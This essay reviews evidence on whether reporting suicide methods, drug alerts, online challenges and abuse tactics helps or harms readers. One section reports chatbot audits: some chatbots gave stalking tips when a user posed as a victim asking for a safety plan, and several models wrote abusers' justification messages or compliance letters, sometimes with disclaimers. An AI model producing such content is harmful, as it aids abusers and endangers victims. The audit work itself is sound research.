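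For the same reason, the results from Ontario and Toronto are weak evidence against any particular rule. Journalists followed the guidelines only partly, and even full compliance might have too small an effect to detect. Suppose news coverage causes 3% of Greater Toronto's 70 suicides a month, and better reporting halves that. This would prevent about one death a month, but the margin of error was nearly seven deaths in each direction.

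The case for leaving out methods therefore depends mostly on other evidence and on how little most readers lose without them. After a celebrity's suicide, suicides by the same method rise more than suicides overall, and some new methods have spread widely after newspapers described them. Readers can still learn who died, what their life was like and whether an institution failed the person, so omitting the method does little harm even if it turns out to prevent no deaths.

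Adding a helpline also takes little effort, but in the earlier model it can only increase *c*, the share of harmful acts that a caveat prevents. Leaving out the method limits *a*, the share of people at risk who have the detail. A helpline can't reduce *a* because it can't make readers forget what they have read.

Keeping methods secret could do serious harm if it stopped people from restricting access to a new one. Thomas and colleagues recommend that countries monitor deaths closely enough to spot new methods early. Coroners and health officials could then act on the details without newspapers publishing them.

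### The public's right to know

Journalists have objected to such rules because they doubt the evidence and because they think the public has a right to know. In 2009, the year the Canadian Psychiatric Association issued its guidelines, *The Globe and Mail* published an article headlined "Burying the story won't stop suicide". Five years later, Canadian journalists wrote their own guidelines, *Mindset*. Sinyor and colleagues report that the first edition advised against detailing methods, but also suggested that imitative suicides do not happen and urged reporters to "cover suicides the same way they cover murders". In the following months, harmful content did not decrease, and detailed descriptions of methods became more common. A celebrity's suicide during that period makes the change hard to interpret.

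The claim that imitation doesn't happen is hard to defend, but someone can accept that reports cause some deaths and still believe the public has a right to know about a suicide in custody, or about a hospital that ignored a patient's warnings. In such cases even the general type of method may matter, because it may show what the institution failed to prevent, but the quantities and steps almost never matter. The World Health Organization lets journalists decide whether to report a suicide and allows a brief, general mention of the method, so they can cover most of these stories within its guidelines.

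The objection is much stronger against the Vienna agreement. Not reporting suicides at all keeps the public from learning about failures as well as methods, yet this approach had the most impressive results. Because those results came from a stricter rule, they don't directly support a milder one.

Assisted suicide is a harder case because where it is legal, as it has been in Austria since 2022, people may need information about it to make a decision. Niederkrotenthaler and Kapitany say they do not want to make the subject taboo, and ask journalists to cover palliative care and other ways of coping as well as the stories of people who chose to die. They also object to newspapers announcing a planned death, as two Austrian outlets did in September 2025, because publicity may make it harder for the person to change their mind. They think imitation is likely here too, but they found only one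 piece of original research on it, a case study from Switzerland.

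## Public warnings about drugs, online challenges and dangerous websites

Newspapers have good reason to investigate dangerous websites, because parents and lawmakers can't respond to a site they have never heard of. But vulnerable readers may first hear of the site from the same article, and search records sometimes show this happening.

### Searches for suicide forums

In 2021, a national American news outlet published an investigation of websites that promote suicide and named one of them. Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues (2024), in *Internet Search Activity for Intentional Self-Harm Forums After a High-Profile News Publication*, sampled Google searches from the six months before and after publication. They used the earlier searches to forecast search volume for the week the story came out. Searches for the named site were 842% above the forecast (95% confidence interval 393% to 2,979%),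 and searches for such sites in general were 564% above it (366% to 1,108%).

Searches then fell, but even excluding the week of publication, those for the named site were 90% higher than in the previous six months and those for the whole group were 80% higher, with no sign of fading. The 80% rise was still small in absolute terms, at about five extra searches in every 10 million. Only about a third of the extra searches seem to have been for the named site. Perhaps people who looked up one forum went on to find others, or perhaps readers learned from the story that such forums exist, in which case leaving out the name would have prevented only part of the rise.

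The study had no comparison group, so later events could have kept the searches high, though the jump in the first week is hard to explain without the story. The bigger uncertainty is who was searching, because Google's data do not separate suicidal teenagers from worried parents or curious readers. Google showed the national crisis line as the first result for every term in the study, so searchers received a caveat before they reached any forum. Nobody knows how many used the crisis line.

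The same team's *Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death* (2024) compared monthly searches for these sites with American suicides from 2010 to 2021. Among people aged 10 to 24, suicides by one class of method were 1.79 times as common in months with 22 searches per 10 million as in months with none (1.06 to 3.03). The overall suicide rate in this age group was not associated with searches, and suicides by another class of method fell in the following months. Some people may therefore have switched methods. Among adults under 65, suicides were 10% higher one month after searches reached 9 per 10 million.

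A second statistical model gave different results. There was no association among adults, and among young people searches were associated with the total number of suicides but not clearly with the class of method that had stood out before. The researchers had also removed the peaks that followed news coverage and similar events, so their results don't establish whether people who reach a forum through a news story are at the same risk as those who look for one unprompted.

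Other studies give little reason to use searches as a proxy for suicide deaths. Khodabandehloo, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *The association between Google Trends suicide-related Internet searches and self-harm hospitalizations*, found only a weak association in Canada between self-harm hospitalizations and searches for a phrase asking how to die by suicide. *The Validity of Google Trends Search Volumes for Behavioral Forecasting* describes an American analysis in which searches for "suicide" and suicide deaths moved in opposite directions (correlation −0.90), though it covered only four years.

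Kelsall and colleagues recommend that journalists avoid naming specific sources of suicide instructions. That seems right even on this evidence, because an article can explain how such a forum operates, and who failed to act against it, without naming it. HoldtheFrontPage's *Charity issues warning over journalists naming websites linked to suicide* reports that the British charity Samaritans had already asked for this in 2019.

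### Challenges that few people had tried

On 15 September 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published advice for parents on the misuse of medicines. One of its examples was a social media "challenge" to cook food in a cold remedy. TikTok told Fox News that users had searched for the challenge fewer than five times on the day before the advice was published. By 21 September, TikTok had recorded about 7,000 searches.

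These figures came from a company that wanted to show the challenge wasn't trending on its platform, though they are often taken as evidence that the FDA created the craze. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found that Google searches had peaked higher in January 2022, eight months before the warning. The September spike on Google came five days after the FDA's statement and largely began with news reports about it, so the agency's page probably reached far fewer people than the journalists did. Snopes (2022), another fact-checking site, found no evidence that more than a few people had taken part. The hashtag had 1.2 million views, but many of the trending videos showed people reacting with shock or disgust. Curiosity about something revolting explains the searches at least as well as a wish to eat it.

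The FDA replied that it had spotted the trend through routine safety monitoring and wanted to prevent harm. It had some reason to act early, because an earlier challenge involving another medicine had led to hospital admissions and a death. But the agency had warned the public about that challenge too, and the warning evidently did not prevent all the harm.

In another case, the challenge did not exist. In February 2019, stories spread that a frightening face was appearing in children's videos and setting viewers tasks that ended in self-harm or suicide. Andy Phippen and Emma Bond, British researchers who study online safety, trace the panic partly to a police press release. The force had received no reports of the challenge and admitted there was no evidence it existed. News outlets, celebrities and safety organisations passed the warning on, and by the end of the week there had been nearly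 35,000 searches for the challenge's name, a rise of 45,000% on the week before.

That percentage implies only about 78 searches in the previous week, which is too few for a whole country. The data presumably cover a limited group of users, and the percentage is so large mostly because there were so few searches to begin with. Still, searches clearly rose. Phippen and Bond also describe a head teacher who called an assembly to warn primary school pupils about the challenge and then told them not to search for it. They conclude in *Digital Ghost Stories; Impact, Risks and Reasons* that such warnings merely raise curiosity and send people to the content.

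A hoax is the worst case for a warning because there are no harmful acts to prevent. The warning can frighten children or give someone an idea, and its only possible benefit is to reassure people who have already heard the story. The Department for Education's *Harmful online challenges and online hoaxes* (2021), which advises English schools, says that naming a hoax and warning about it directly is generally unhelpful. It cites evidence from Childline, a British children's helpline, that young people often seek support after well-meaning parents or schools have shown them distressing material.

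The department treats real challenges differently. If a school is confident that pupils know about a challenge and are taking part, it should address the danger, possibly with only the age group or individuals at risk. The Welsh Government's *Advice for schools* is stricter. It tells teachers to explain how to deal with any harmful challenge and to avoid naming even dangerous ones, because naming them could spread them. The English rule makes more sense when pupils are already injuring themselves, but it requires teachers to work out quickly whether the story is true. In Northern Ireland, the INEQE Group's *Responding to Online Challenges and Hoaxes* (2025) tells schools to verify first and to prepare calm letters in advance.

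*Helping our community stay safe while having fun on TikTok* (Evans, 2021) summarises a survey TikTok commissioned of more than 10,000 teenagers, parents and teachers in ten countries. Of the teenagers who had come across hoaxes about suicide or self-harm, 31% reported a negative effect. Of those, 63% (about a fifth of all the teenagers exposed) said it affected their mental health. Among parents, 56% said they would not mention such a hoax unless their child raised it first. TikTok decided to remove alarmist warnings about hoaxes but still allow posts that try to calm people down.

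Only 0.3% of the teenagers said they had taken part in a challenge they considered very dangerous. At that rate, a warning to a school of 1,000 would reach 997 pupils who had not taken part, some of whom might not have known about the challenge. However, teenagers may underreport taking part, and those who died or were badly injured could not answer a survey.

Warnings can also recur years after a check finds no evidence for them. In 2015, Snopes investigated a supposed challenge to overdose on a common medicine and found no evidence that anyone had taken part. Most posts about it were warnings or news stories. Ten years later, health authorities in several European countries warned of the same challenge (Fakti, 2025). Three Swiss cantons also asked pharmacies to be more careful about selling the medicine to young people (Swissinfo). The cantons could have made that request privately, which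 would have reached pharmacists without telling teenagers about the challenge.

### Advice for people who already use drugs

Harm reduction assumes that people already know about the behaviour it addresses, so the usual worry that a warning will give them the idea largely doesn't apply. Someone who injects drugs every week knows how to inject, so *a* in the earlier model is close to 1, and saying nothing would keep almost no information from them. Advice can still make each injection less dangerous.

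The remaining worry is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when we feel safer. It works through motivation and has little to do with learning. Suppose people carry out a dangerous act 1,000 times a year and 10 of them die. If advice cuts the risk of each act by a fifth, 8 die, and people would have to carry out the act 1,250 times to bring deaths back to 10. In general, if advice cuts the risk by a share *r*, the number of acts has to rise by a proportion greater than *r*/(1 − *r*) before the advice does more harm than good.

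Syringe services, which give out sterile equipment, have the longest record. *Do Needle Syringe Programs Reduce HIV Infection Among Injecting Drug Users* (Wodak and Cooney, 2006) reviewed the international evidence and found no convincing sign of major unintended harm, including more drug use. Analena Packham's *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (2022) found that new American programmes reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18% but increased opioid deaths. Her comparison assumes that deaths weren't already about to rise where the programmes opened. That is doubtful, because communities often open them when a drug problem is getting worse. But earlier studies, most of which predate the recent rise in overdose deaths, can't rule out her result.

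The sharpest dispute is over naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* recounts that activists began giving it to people who use drugs in the 1990s, often through syringe services. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee (2018) argued that easier access encourages riskier use. They compared American states before and after laws that widened access, and found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts. Deaths did not fall overall, and rose by 14% in the Midwest.

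However, a change in the law is a poor measure of how much naloxone people had, and states passed these laws while the drug supply was becoming more dangerous at different speeds in different regions. *How do naloxone-based interventions work to reduce overdose deaths*, a review, also objects that the moral-hazard research does not explain what circumstances would lead to more deaths.

Studies that follow individuals have not found the predicted change in behaviour. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) cites a systematic review by Tse and colleagues, which found five studies of drug use after people received naloxone. None found an increase, though few controlled for other influences. The paper's own analysis covers the 189 people, out of an Australian cohort of 1,328, who had suitable interviews before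 and after training. They injected an average of 10.0 times a week before training and 12.9 times after it. When the researchers compared each person with themselves and adjusted for changes such as housing and income, they estimated a 9% fall in injecting frequency, with a range from a 31% fall to a 20% rise.

A 20% rise would matter, but by the formula above it would cancel the benefit only if naloxone prevented less than about 17% of the deaths that the same number of injections would otherwise cause. Naloxone could therefore have a large benefit even with some risk compensation. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* (2024), a time-series study of pharmacies, also concluded that its results fit earlier work refuting the moral-hazard argument.

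*Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, a small interview study, suggests why naloxone might not encourage riskier drug use. People who had been revived with it described severe withdrawal symptoms that they would go to great lengths to avoid. All the participants denied taking more risks because naloxone was available, although they thought other people might. This is weaker evidence than the cohort study because people are not always good judges of their own motives.

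Drug checking services give more specific information by analysing a sample and telling the person what is in it, and sometimes how strong it is. *Drug checking services for people who use drugs* (Maghsoudi, Tanguay and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 90 studies and found that results appeared to influence what people did or intended to do, particularly when the contents were unexpected. Much of the evidence is self-reported. In the survey *Harm reduction behaviours and harm experiences* (2024), for example, 53% of the 246 people who had used a New Zealand service said it had changed their behaviour. Most of the others thought their drug use was already safe.

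Evaluators in Zurich reported in *Drug Checking* (2011) that the city's drug-checking service, which includes a consultation, did not encourage consumption. Its users had not taken most party drugs more often over the years. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show what they would have done without the service. In July 2026, Tobias, Del Amo and colleagues wrote in *Discordant Drug Checking Results and Risk Reduction Behaviours* that the effect of drug checking on behaviour had been sparsely evaluated.

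### Alerts about strong batches

When a health agency warns that a dangerously strong batch of a drug is in circulation, the warning can help people who want to avoid an overdose, but someone who has been paying for weak drugs may hear it as a recommendation.

Keygan, Willoughby and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised test with 625 Australians who had taken a particular party drug in the past year. They asked 441 participants to read an alert about strong pills and imagine owning pills that might match the description. The other 184 read no alert and imagined owning pills that might be twice as strong as usual.

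| Intention | Saw an alert | Saw no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Not take the drug | 45.4% | 20.7% |
| Take a smaller first dose than usual | 46.7% | 69.0% |
| Take the usual first dose or more | 7.9% | 10.3% |

The alert mainly led people who would otherwise have taken less to say they would take none. It made no clear difference to the small group who would not cut down. People who didn't see the alert also knew that the pills might be strong, so the experiment compared an alert with a plain statement of the same danger. Telling people nothing might have had much worse results.

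The alert had 18 versions. Some gave the drug's strength as a number, some mentioned death, and some advised abstinence while others explained how to take the drug more safely. None of these differences significantly changed people's intentions, so the advice on safer use did not noticeably encourage use, nor did stating the strength or mentioning death noticeably discourage it. With about 25 people per version, only fairly large differences would have shown up.

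People also reported only what they intended to do, and the two groups had different answer options. Those who saw an alert could answer "no, because I saw the alert", from which they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear. The researchers also excluded people who gave certain other reasons for declining, and 685 people had quit the survey before the main questions.

Kerr, Small and colleagues (2013) interviewed 18 people in Vancouver who injected drugs about a 2011 warning of a strong drug supply and a rise in fatal overdoses. Nearly all of them knew about the warning, but many said they had sought out the strong drug. The researchers concluded that the campaign had limited effect and had worsened the risk of overdose in some ways. The interviews show that a safety alert can lead some people to seek out the drug, but 18 interviews can't establish how common this was or whether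 the campaign caused any deaths.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Keygan's participants imagined that they already owned the pills, so the experiment could not detect anyone going out to buy them. The Vancouver interviewees regularly used a different drug and valued it in large part for its strength. People who depend on a drug may also have a tolerance that makes ordinary doses feel weak.

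Drug buyers can also start looking for a strong batch without an official alert. A field note in *Practices of care among people who buy, use, and sell drugs* describes a buyer who heard that a new batch had knocked the seller out and immediately asked for some. If buyers already hear about strong batches this way, an alert may mostly reach people who would have heard anyway, and it can at least add advice that the seller doesn't give.

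An agency could also send the alert to health and other workers instead of the public. *We don't live in a harm reduction world* describes Australian work on alerts designed for these workers. A clinic or ambulance service that knows about a strong batch can prepare for overdoses and speak to patients individually. Such an alert reaches fewer people looking for the drug, but also fewer who would avoid it if warned.

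### Campaigns that may have encouraged what they opposed

Between 1998 and 2004, the US Congress gave nearly $1 billion to the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which showed television and other advertisements to most American teenagers. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) used four rounds of interviews with a national sample, starting with 8,117 young people and ending with 5,126. Most of the analyses found no effect. But those who had seen more advertisements in one round were later less determined to avoid the drug the campaign mainly targeted, and saw less disapproval of it around them. Those who had seen more in the third round were also more likely to have started using the drug by the fourth.

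The association between seeing the advertisements and starting drug use was weak, at 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.22. The researchers did not randomly assign teenagers to see the advertisements, and teenagers who watch more television may differ in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The evidence that the campaign failed to reduce drug use is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increased drug use.

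Hornik and colleagues suggested that a boomerang effect could come from reactance, or from constant advertisements against a drug implying that many young people take it, which is Cialdini's point about descriptive norms. Neither explanation requires teenagers to learn how to obtain or use a drug, so a campaign that leaves out those details might still backfire.

A British campaign of the 1980s had a more mixed result, according to *Just say know*, a history of drug education. A market research company surveyed 700 people aged 13 to 20 before and after the campaign. Afterwards, young people, including those most at risk, said they were less likely to accept the drug from a friend. But more of them also wrongly believed that using it inevitably led to death. The survey measured only what young people said, and other events might have changed their answers. The false belief could also make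 later campaigns less credible to teenagers who meet someone who has used the drug and survived.

Naming the everyday products that people inhale to get high may be the main hazard in warning about them, because many are already in the house. American prevention groups have therefore advised teachers to talk about poisons and pollutants in general, and not to list the products or describe how people misuse them. This advice appears to rest on educators' judgement rather than trials. It is sensible for children who have never heard of the practice, but parents need a list to know which products to lock away.

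Research on eating-disorder prevention offers more direct evidence about the effects of describing symptoms. *Are Two Interventions Worse Than None?* (Mann, Nolen-Hoeksema and colleagues, 1997) tested a session in which students who had recovered from eating disorders described their experiences to first-year women and gave them information. At follow-up, women who had attended reported slightly more symptoms than those who had not. The researchers thought the session might have reduced the stigma of eating disorders and so made them seem more normal.

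*Primary Prevention of Eating Disorders: Might It Do More Harm Than Good?* (Carter, Stewart and colleagues, 1997) describes a trial of eight lessons about eating disorders with 46 schoolgirls aged 13 and 14. The girls learned the material, and at first their attitudes improved, but six months later they were restricting their food more than before the lessons. The study had no control group, and dieting tends to become more common at that age, so the lessons may not have caused the increase.

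Later research suggests that eating disorder prevention can work. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Eating Disorder Prevention Programs* (2007), Stice, Shaw and Marti found that about half of the programmes reduced at least one risk factor. The most effective ones tended to be interactive and to have participants argue against the ideal of thinness rather than teach them about the disorders. The programmes differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of describing symptoms. But a programme can evidently work without describing symptoms, so even a small risk from including them is hard to justify.

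### Whom a detail helps

Harm reduction shows that practical detail can be safe to give when the audience already carries out the act. Labeling detail as harm reduction does not make it safe, however, because the same sentence can make an act safer for one reader and more lethal for another, as in these examples, where Q again stands for a quantity.

| Detail | Someone who wants to avoid harm | Someone who wants to cause or suffer it |
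|---|---|---|
| "Don't use alone, and keep naloxone nearby." | Has a better chance of surviving | Gains almost nothing |
| "This batch is stronger than usual." | Can avoid it or take less | May look for it |
| "More than Q can kill." | Can stay below Q | Can exceed Q |
| "This is where to get it and how to prepare it." | Gains something only if they would have done it anyway | May now be able to do it |

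The first sentence is the easiest to justify because a reader learns very little by reversing the advice. The warning about Q is the most deceptive because it is also a claim about effectiveness.

Miller (2009), in *Safe using messages may not be enough to promote behaviour change*, interviewed 60 regular users of an injected drug in Australia. Many said they were indifferent to death, more than half had overdosed before, and 35% did nothing to prevent overdoses. Someone indifferent to death might not seek out a lethal dose but might not try to avoid one either, and a safety limit gives them no reason to start avoiding one.

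A writer can sometimes leave the number out of a warning about a limit and still protect people. A parent whose child has swallowed a medicine needs to be told to call a poison centre immediately, whatever the amount. The number would not help the parent, and it could do harm if it persuaded them to wait.

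## Describing coercive and manipulative tactics

Charities and governments describe the tactics of abusive partners, stalkers and fraudsters so that people can recognise them, but offenders can read these descriptions too. There is very little direct evidence on whether victims gain more from them than offenders do. None of the studies below measured gains for both groups, and most measured attitudes or graded text, so the argument depends largely on what victims and offenders are likely to know already.

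### What victims and abusers already know

Coercive control is a pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that wears down a person's freedom. A victim usually knows the facts, such as that her partner insists on seeing her phone, but may think of them as love or her own fault. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, argue that she lacks the concept of control, and cite research suggesting that people usually start seeking help once they define their situation as abuse. Some resist that definition for a long time, as in the quotation that Bhattacharya, Bishop and Gustafson (2026) used to title a conference paper, *I Tried Every Single Thing to Invalidate the Fact That He's Abusive*.

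An abuser can think of checking a partner's phone or forbidding an evening out without reading a list of tactics. *This is Abuse… Or is it?* (Gadd, Corr and colleagues, 2014) reports a discussion with three young men, aged 16 and 17, who had abused a partner. When the researchers described a man who threatened his girlfriend over her clothes, all three recognised the behaviour at once and had a slang word for it. In the earlier model, *a* is close to 1 for tactics like this, so describing them should add few harmful acts.

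The evidence that describing these tactics helps victims is weaker than the argument for doing so. Gadd and colleagues report, based on comments on a British government campaign's website, that many young women began to recognise their own experiences as abusive through the campaign. The government also cited a survey of 800 young people, in which eight in ten said the campaign had made them more likely to act if they or a friend were in an abusive relationship. The government published no answers from before the campaign, and nobody checked what the young people did afterwards.

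*An online healthy relationship tool and safety decision aid for women experiencing intimate partner violence* (Hegarty, Tarzia and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that followed 422 women in Australia for a year. Half used an interactive site that helped them assess their relationship and plan for their safety, and the others read a static site about partner violence. The groups did not differ meaningfully in depression or in confidence about coping. But both sites described abuse, so the trial can't show the effect of describing it compared with not describing it.

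### Teaching people to spot manipulation

In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues warned past fraud victims about a telephone scam. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer tried a mock scam on them. Some had been warned about the same scam and others about a different one. Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer. The warning about the same scam led to more outright refusals, but it lost some of its effect over time, while the other did not. A general lesson may therefore protect people without describing every version of a fraud.

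The largest tests of this approach concern misinformation. They draw on inoculation theory, which holds that people resist a manipulative argument better after seeing a weakened example of it with an explanation of the trick. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising the techniques. The researchers then ran videos as YouTube advertisements in a test with 22,632 users. Those who had seen one identified the technique correctly about five percentage points more often than those who had not.

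An earlier project taught the techniques from the manipulator's side. *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019) describes a game in which players run a fictional disinformation outlet and use six techniques to win followers. About 15,000 players rated misleading posts as less reliable after playing than before, but the study had no control group.

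Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games meant to teach players to spot fake news in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They concluded that players mostly became more likely to call any news item false, rather than better at telling true items from false ones. A list of abuse tactics could have the same flaw. If it made readers see control in every jealous remark, they would still score well on a test that included only abusive relationships.

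These experiments measured ratings, recognition and willingness to share posts, but none measured whether people used the techniques on others. The closest sign of harm came from the European video trial mentioned earlier, in which some viewers became slightly more willing to share certain manipulative posts. Even evidence that these lessons are safe would not easily apply to advice about stalking. Almost everyone encounters misinformation and few people produce it, but abusers may make up a much larger share of those who look up ways to track a partner.

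### Programmes and campaigns for abusive men

The Power and Control Wheel is a diagram of abusive tactics that staff at a project in Duluth, Minnesota, drew up in the 1980s from abused women's accounts. Some programmes for abusive men use it, as do support groups for women, so victims and offenders often study the same diagram. The worry is that the men will pick up tactics from it or from each other.

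*When Interventions Harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) describes two controlled experiments in which bringing troubled teenagers together in groups increased their problem behaviour. The discussion that Gadd and colleagues led shows how this might happen. After watching the campaign's film, in which a boy pressures his girlfriend into sex, the three young men first condemned him, and one said he would kill anyone who did this to his daughter. Then they imagined the girl reporting the boy to the police, and were soon calling the act harmless and suggesting that it might make sense to scare her into silence. Later, one of them proposed a way to make a girlfriend forget a fight, and the others laughed and agreed.

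This was a single research discussion among three people, and no one knows whether any of them acted on it. A treatment programme would also have staff to challenge such remarks. The idea came from one of the young men rather than from the film, so leaving tactics out of the film would not have prevented the exchange.

Babcock, Green and Robie (2004), in *Does batterers' treatment work?*, combined 22 studies and found that programmes for abusive men reduced repeat violence only slightly more than arrest alone. The programmes therefore probably don't make most men more violent. But repeat violence is a poor measure of what men learn, because a man who learned to control his partner without hitting her would count as a success.

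Public campaigns have had mixed results with men. After one campaign of television, newspaper and billboard advertisements, women saw domestic violence as more serious and knew more about services, while men's attitudes either did not change or moved in the opposite direction. The NSMC's *'Strength to change'*, an evaluation of a campaign in Hull, England, reports no sign of a backlash, although 60% of men aged 18 to 50 had come across the campaign. The Communication Initiative's *Impact Data* reports that awareness of support services rose during a similar campaign in Western Australia, based on four telephone surveys of men there.

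The Hull and Australian campaigns targeted abusive men, and the Australian one promoted a helpline for them. That may explain the better reception, but the evaluations measured different things, so the results can only be compared roughly. A backlash of this kind is a boomerang effect, like those in health campaigns. It concerns whether men accept the message and is little evidence of whether they learn tactics from it.

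### Advice about tracking

A victim of secret surveillance may not know about it, and so needs different advice from someone whose partner openly demands her location. The table describes one tactic from both sides, with letters in place of the specifics.

| | Written for the victim | Written for the offender |
|---|---|---|
| What the tactic is | "Some abusers secretly track where their partner goes." | "You can secretly track where your partner goes." |
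| What it looks like, or how to do it | "He keeps turning up where you are, or knows about trips you never mentioned." | "Use tool T, and hide it with setting S." |
| What to do next | "Before you remove anything, contact a specialist service from a phone he can't get at." | "If she becomes suspicious, do R." |

The first row gives both readers the same information. In the second row, the victim's version describes effects that she can compare with her own life without knowing which tool the offender used. An offender who read it would learn only to hide what he knows, and he would still need T and S. The two versions become more alike as the victim's advice becomes more technical, because an offender who reads where to look for T also learns where she will look.

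Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, told McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), for *Invisible No More*, that chatbots had given harmful information when the charity tested them by asking how to stalk someone without the person knowing. Some chatbots have better safeguards and refuse direct requests, but if a user claims to be at risk and asks for a safety plan, even these explain what the stalker might be doing, which Pickering said was "almost like still giving tips". In another test in the report, a chatbot refused to write messages to harass a woman, but supplied insults in the form of a warning when the tester asked what a person should not say.

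McGlynn and colleagues suggest that chatbots might do better to send victims to support services. But Refuge told them that chatbots have begun to refer many more people to its helpline, often people it is not set up to help, and its staff have to redirect them. Specialist help with technology is also scarce. The United States has only three clinics for it, according to *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026).

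Prakash and colleagues asked experts to rate the answers of four AI models to questions about abuse through phones, accounts and other technology. Although the researchers had instructed the models to put survivors' safety first, 81% of the answers were inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective, and 60% left out a critical safety warning. Some of the 114 survivors who reviewed answers worried that the advice ignored the risk that the abuser would become more dangerous. A missing caveat can put the victim at risk, because an abuser may notice when he loses access. The two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

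The questions came from published research and online forums, and the researchers suspected that abusers had written or might have written 54 of the 193 in their sample. This figure can't be used to estimate how many askers are abusers, because the researchers chose questions to cover every type of abuse. They found the forum questions by searching for ones that resembled victims' questions, and abusers' questions were evidently similar enough to turn up too. An assistant that sees only one message will sometimes be unable to tell whether a victim or an abuser wrote it.

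*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable, concluding from a review of 40 studies that general-purpose chatbots consistently gave accurate answers about partner and sexual violence. Technical questions about surveillance are probably harder than general ones about abuse. The review also excluded studies of people using chatbots to cause harm, so its conclusion covers only the benefits.

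### Warnings attached to an abuser's message

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu et al., 2026) tested whether six AI systems would write messages in which an abuser justifies tracking, threatening or harassing a woman, or abusing intimate images of her. Each system received 1,600 prompts in December 2025. Four refused fewer than 1% of the prompts and almost never added a warning. The other two refused most prompts, but many of the responses in which they complied included a disclaimer.

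| System | Refused | Wrote the message with a warning | Wrote it without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1,458 | 68 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,546 | 43 | 11 |

Lyu and her co-authors count a written message as a failure whether or not it comes with a warning. If a warning made the message acceptable, Claude's failure rate would fall from 3.4% to 0.7%, and ChatGPT's from 8.9% to 4.6%. The stricter count makes more sense because the user can copy the message without the warning. When Claude included a warning, it typically called the behaviour wrong, then recast it as care or openness between partners, and ended with the justification the user had asked for.

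Both systems were more lenient when the woman was a partner. In 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described her, ChatGPT failed 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often when she was a wife or girlfriend rather than a stranger or acquaintance. The researchers chose many of the prompts because similar ones had already produced failures, so these ratios do not describe ordinary use.

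Abusers have always made excuses without help, but Lyu and her co-authors argue that an assistant removes the effort of composing a persuasive one. This is plausible, but no abuser took part in the audit, and nobody measured whether excuses written with an assistant change what happens in a relationship.

The researchers also added a preface to the prompts, stating that the request was being evaluated under a European Union directive on violence against women and that outputs supporting digital abuse would be treated as harmful. With this preface, all six systems refused nearly everything. The researchers suggest building similar context into the systems, but they did not test the preface on harmless requests. It might also make an assistant refuse a victim who asks what tracking looks like.

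### Naming control and then giving in

In their other audit, from the summer of 2026, the same researchers posed as a woman whose partner wants to track her phone, and asked for help with a letter apologising for refusing and promising to comply. They collected 3,528 replies from seven models in nine languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models wrote it in 30% of their English replies and 80% of their Chinese replies.

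The replies often combined a useful warning about the partner's behaviour with harmful help. The five models accompanied 67% of the letters they wrote with advice that called his behaviour control or something similar. One reply described the partner's argument as manipulation, then drafted a letter in which the user agreed to share her location. If she sends it, he will see the letter without the warning.

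Lyu and colleagues argue that an assistant should tell the woman that her partner is controlling her and decline to write the apology letter, since writing it would endorse the partner's view that she is at fault. But she could easily write an apology herself, and someone who is frightened may have a good reason to placate her partner for the night. The World Health Organization's handbook for health workers, which the researchers use as a standard, also says that a woman's own wishes should determine her care. Lyu and colleagues did not consult survivors or observe what anyone did after reading a reply, so the advice may matter more than the letter.

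### Coverage of mass killings

Journalists face a related choice about how much detail to give about mass killers. The World Health Organization says that there is less research on imitation of mass killings than on suicide, but that there is some evidence that sensational reports lead to copycat killings. It recommends giving the perpetrators less attention.

In *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026), Mohiyeddini describes the conflicting results. One team found that mass killings cluster in time, as they would if one led to another. Another team used a different definition and statistical model and found no more clustering than expected by chance. A third found that shootings increase coverage but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. Such studies could miss an influence on a few individuals, or a change in how offenders act rather than in how many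 there are.

The criminologist Ray Surette, whose work Mohiyeddini cites, concluded that offenders get instructions more often than motives from the media. He also found that copying is more common in crimes committed for gain, where technique matters most. If he is right, a detailed account of a fraud might teach offenders more than a description of a jealous partner would.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying. In 2002, a Texas jury convicted a mother of murder after an expert witness said that a television drama had recently shown a similar crime, and the prosecution suggested that she had imitated it. No such episode existed, and an appeal court reversed the conviction.

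## Interviews, case files and court records

People who survive a suicide attempt can sometimes describe what they read beforehand and what they made of it. Interviews with them are the closest thing to direct evidence of how people at risk use cautious, factual material, since a death's resemblance to a news report does not show whether the person had read the report. The groups interviewed are small and memories are unreliable, so the interviews are much better evidence of how people can use such material than of how often they do.

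### What people read as their intent rose

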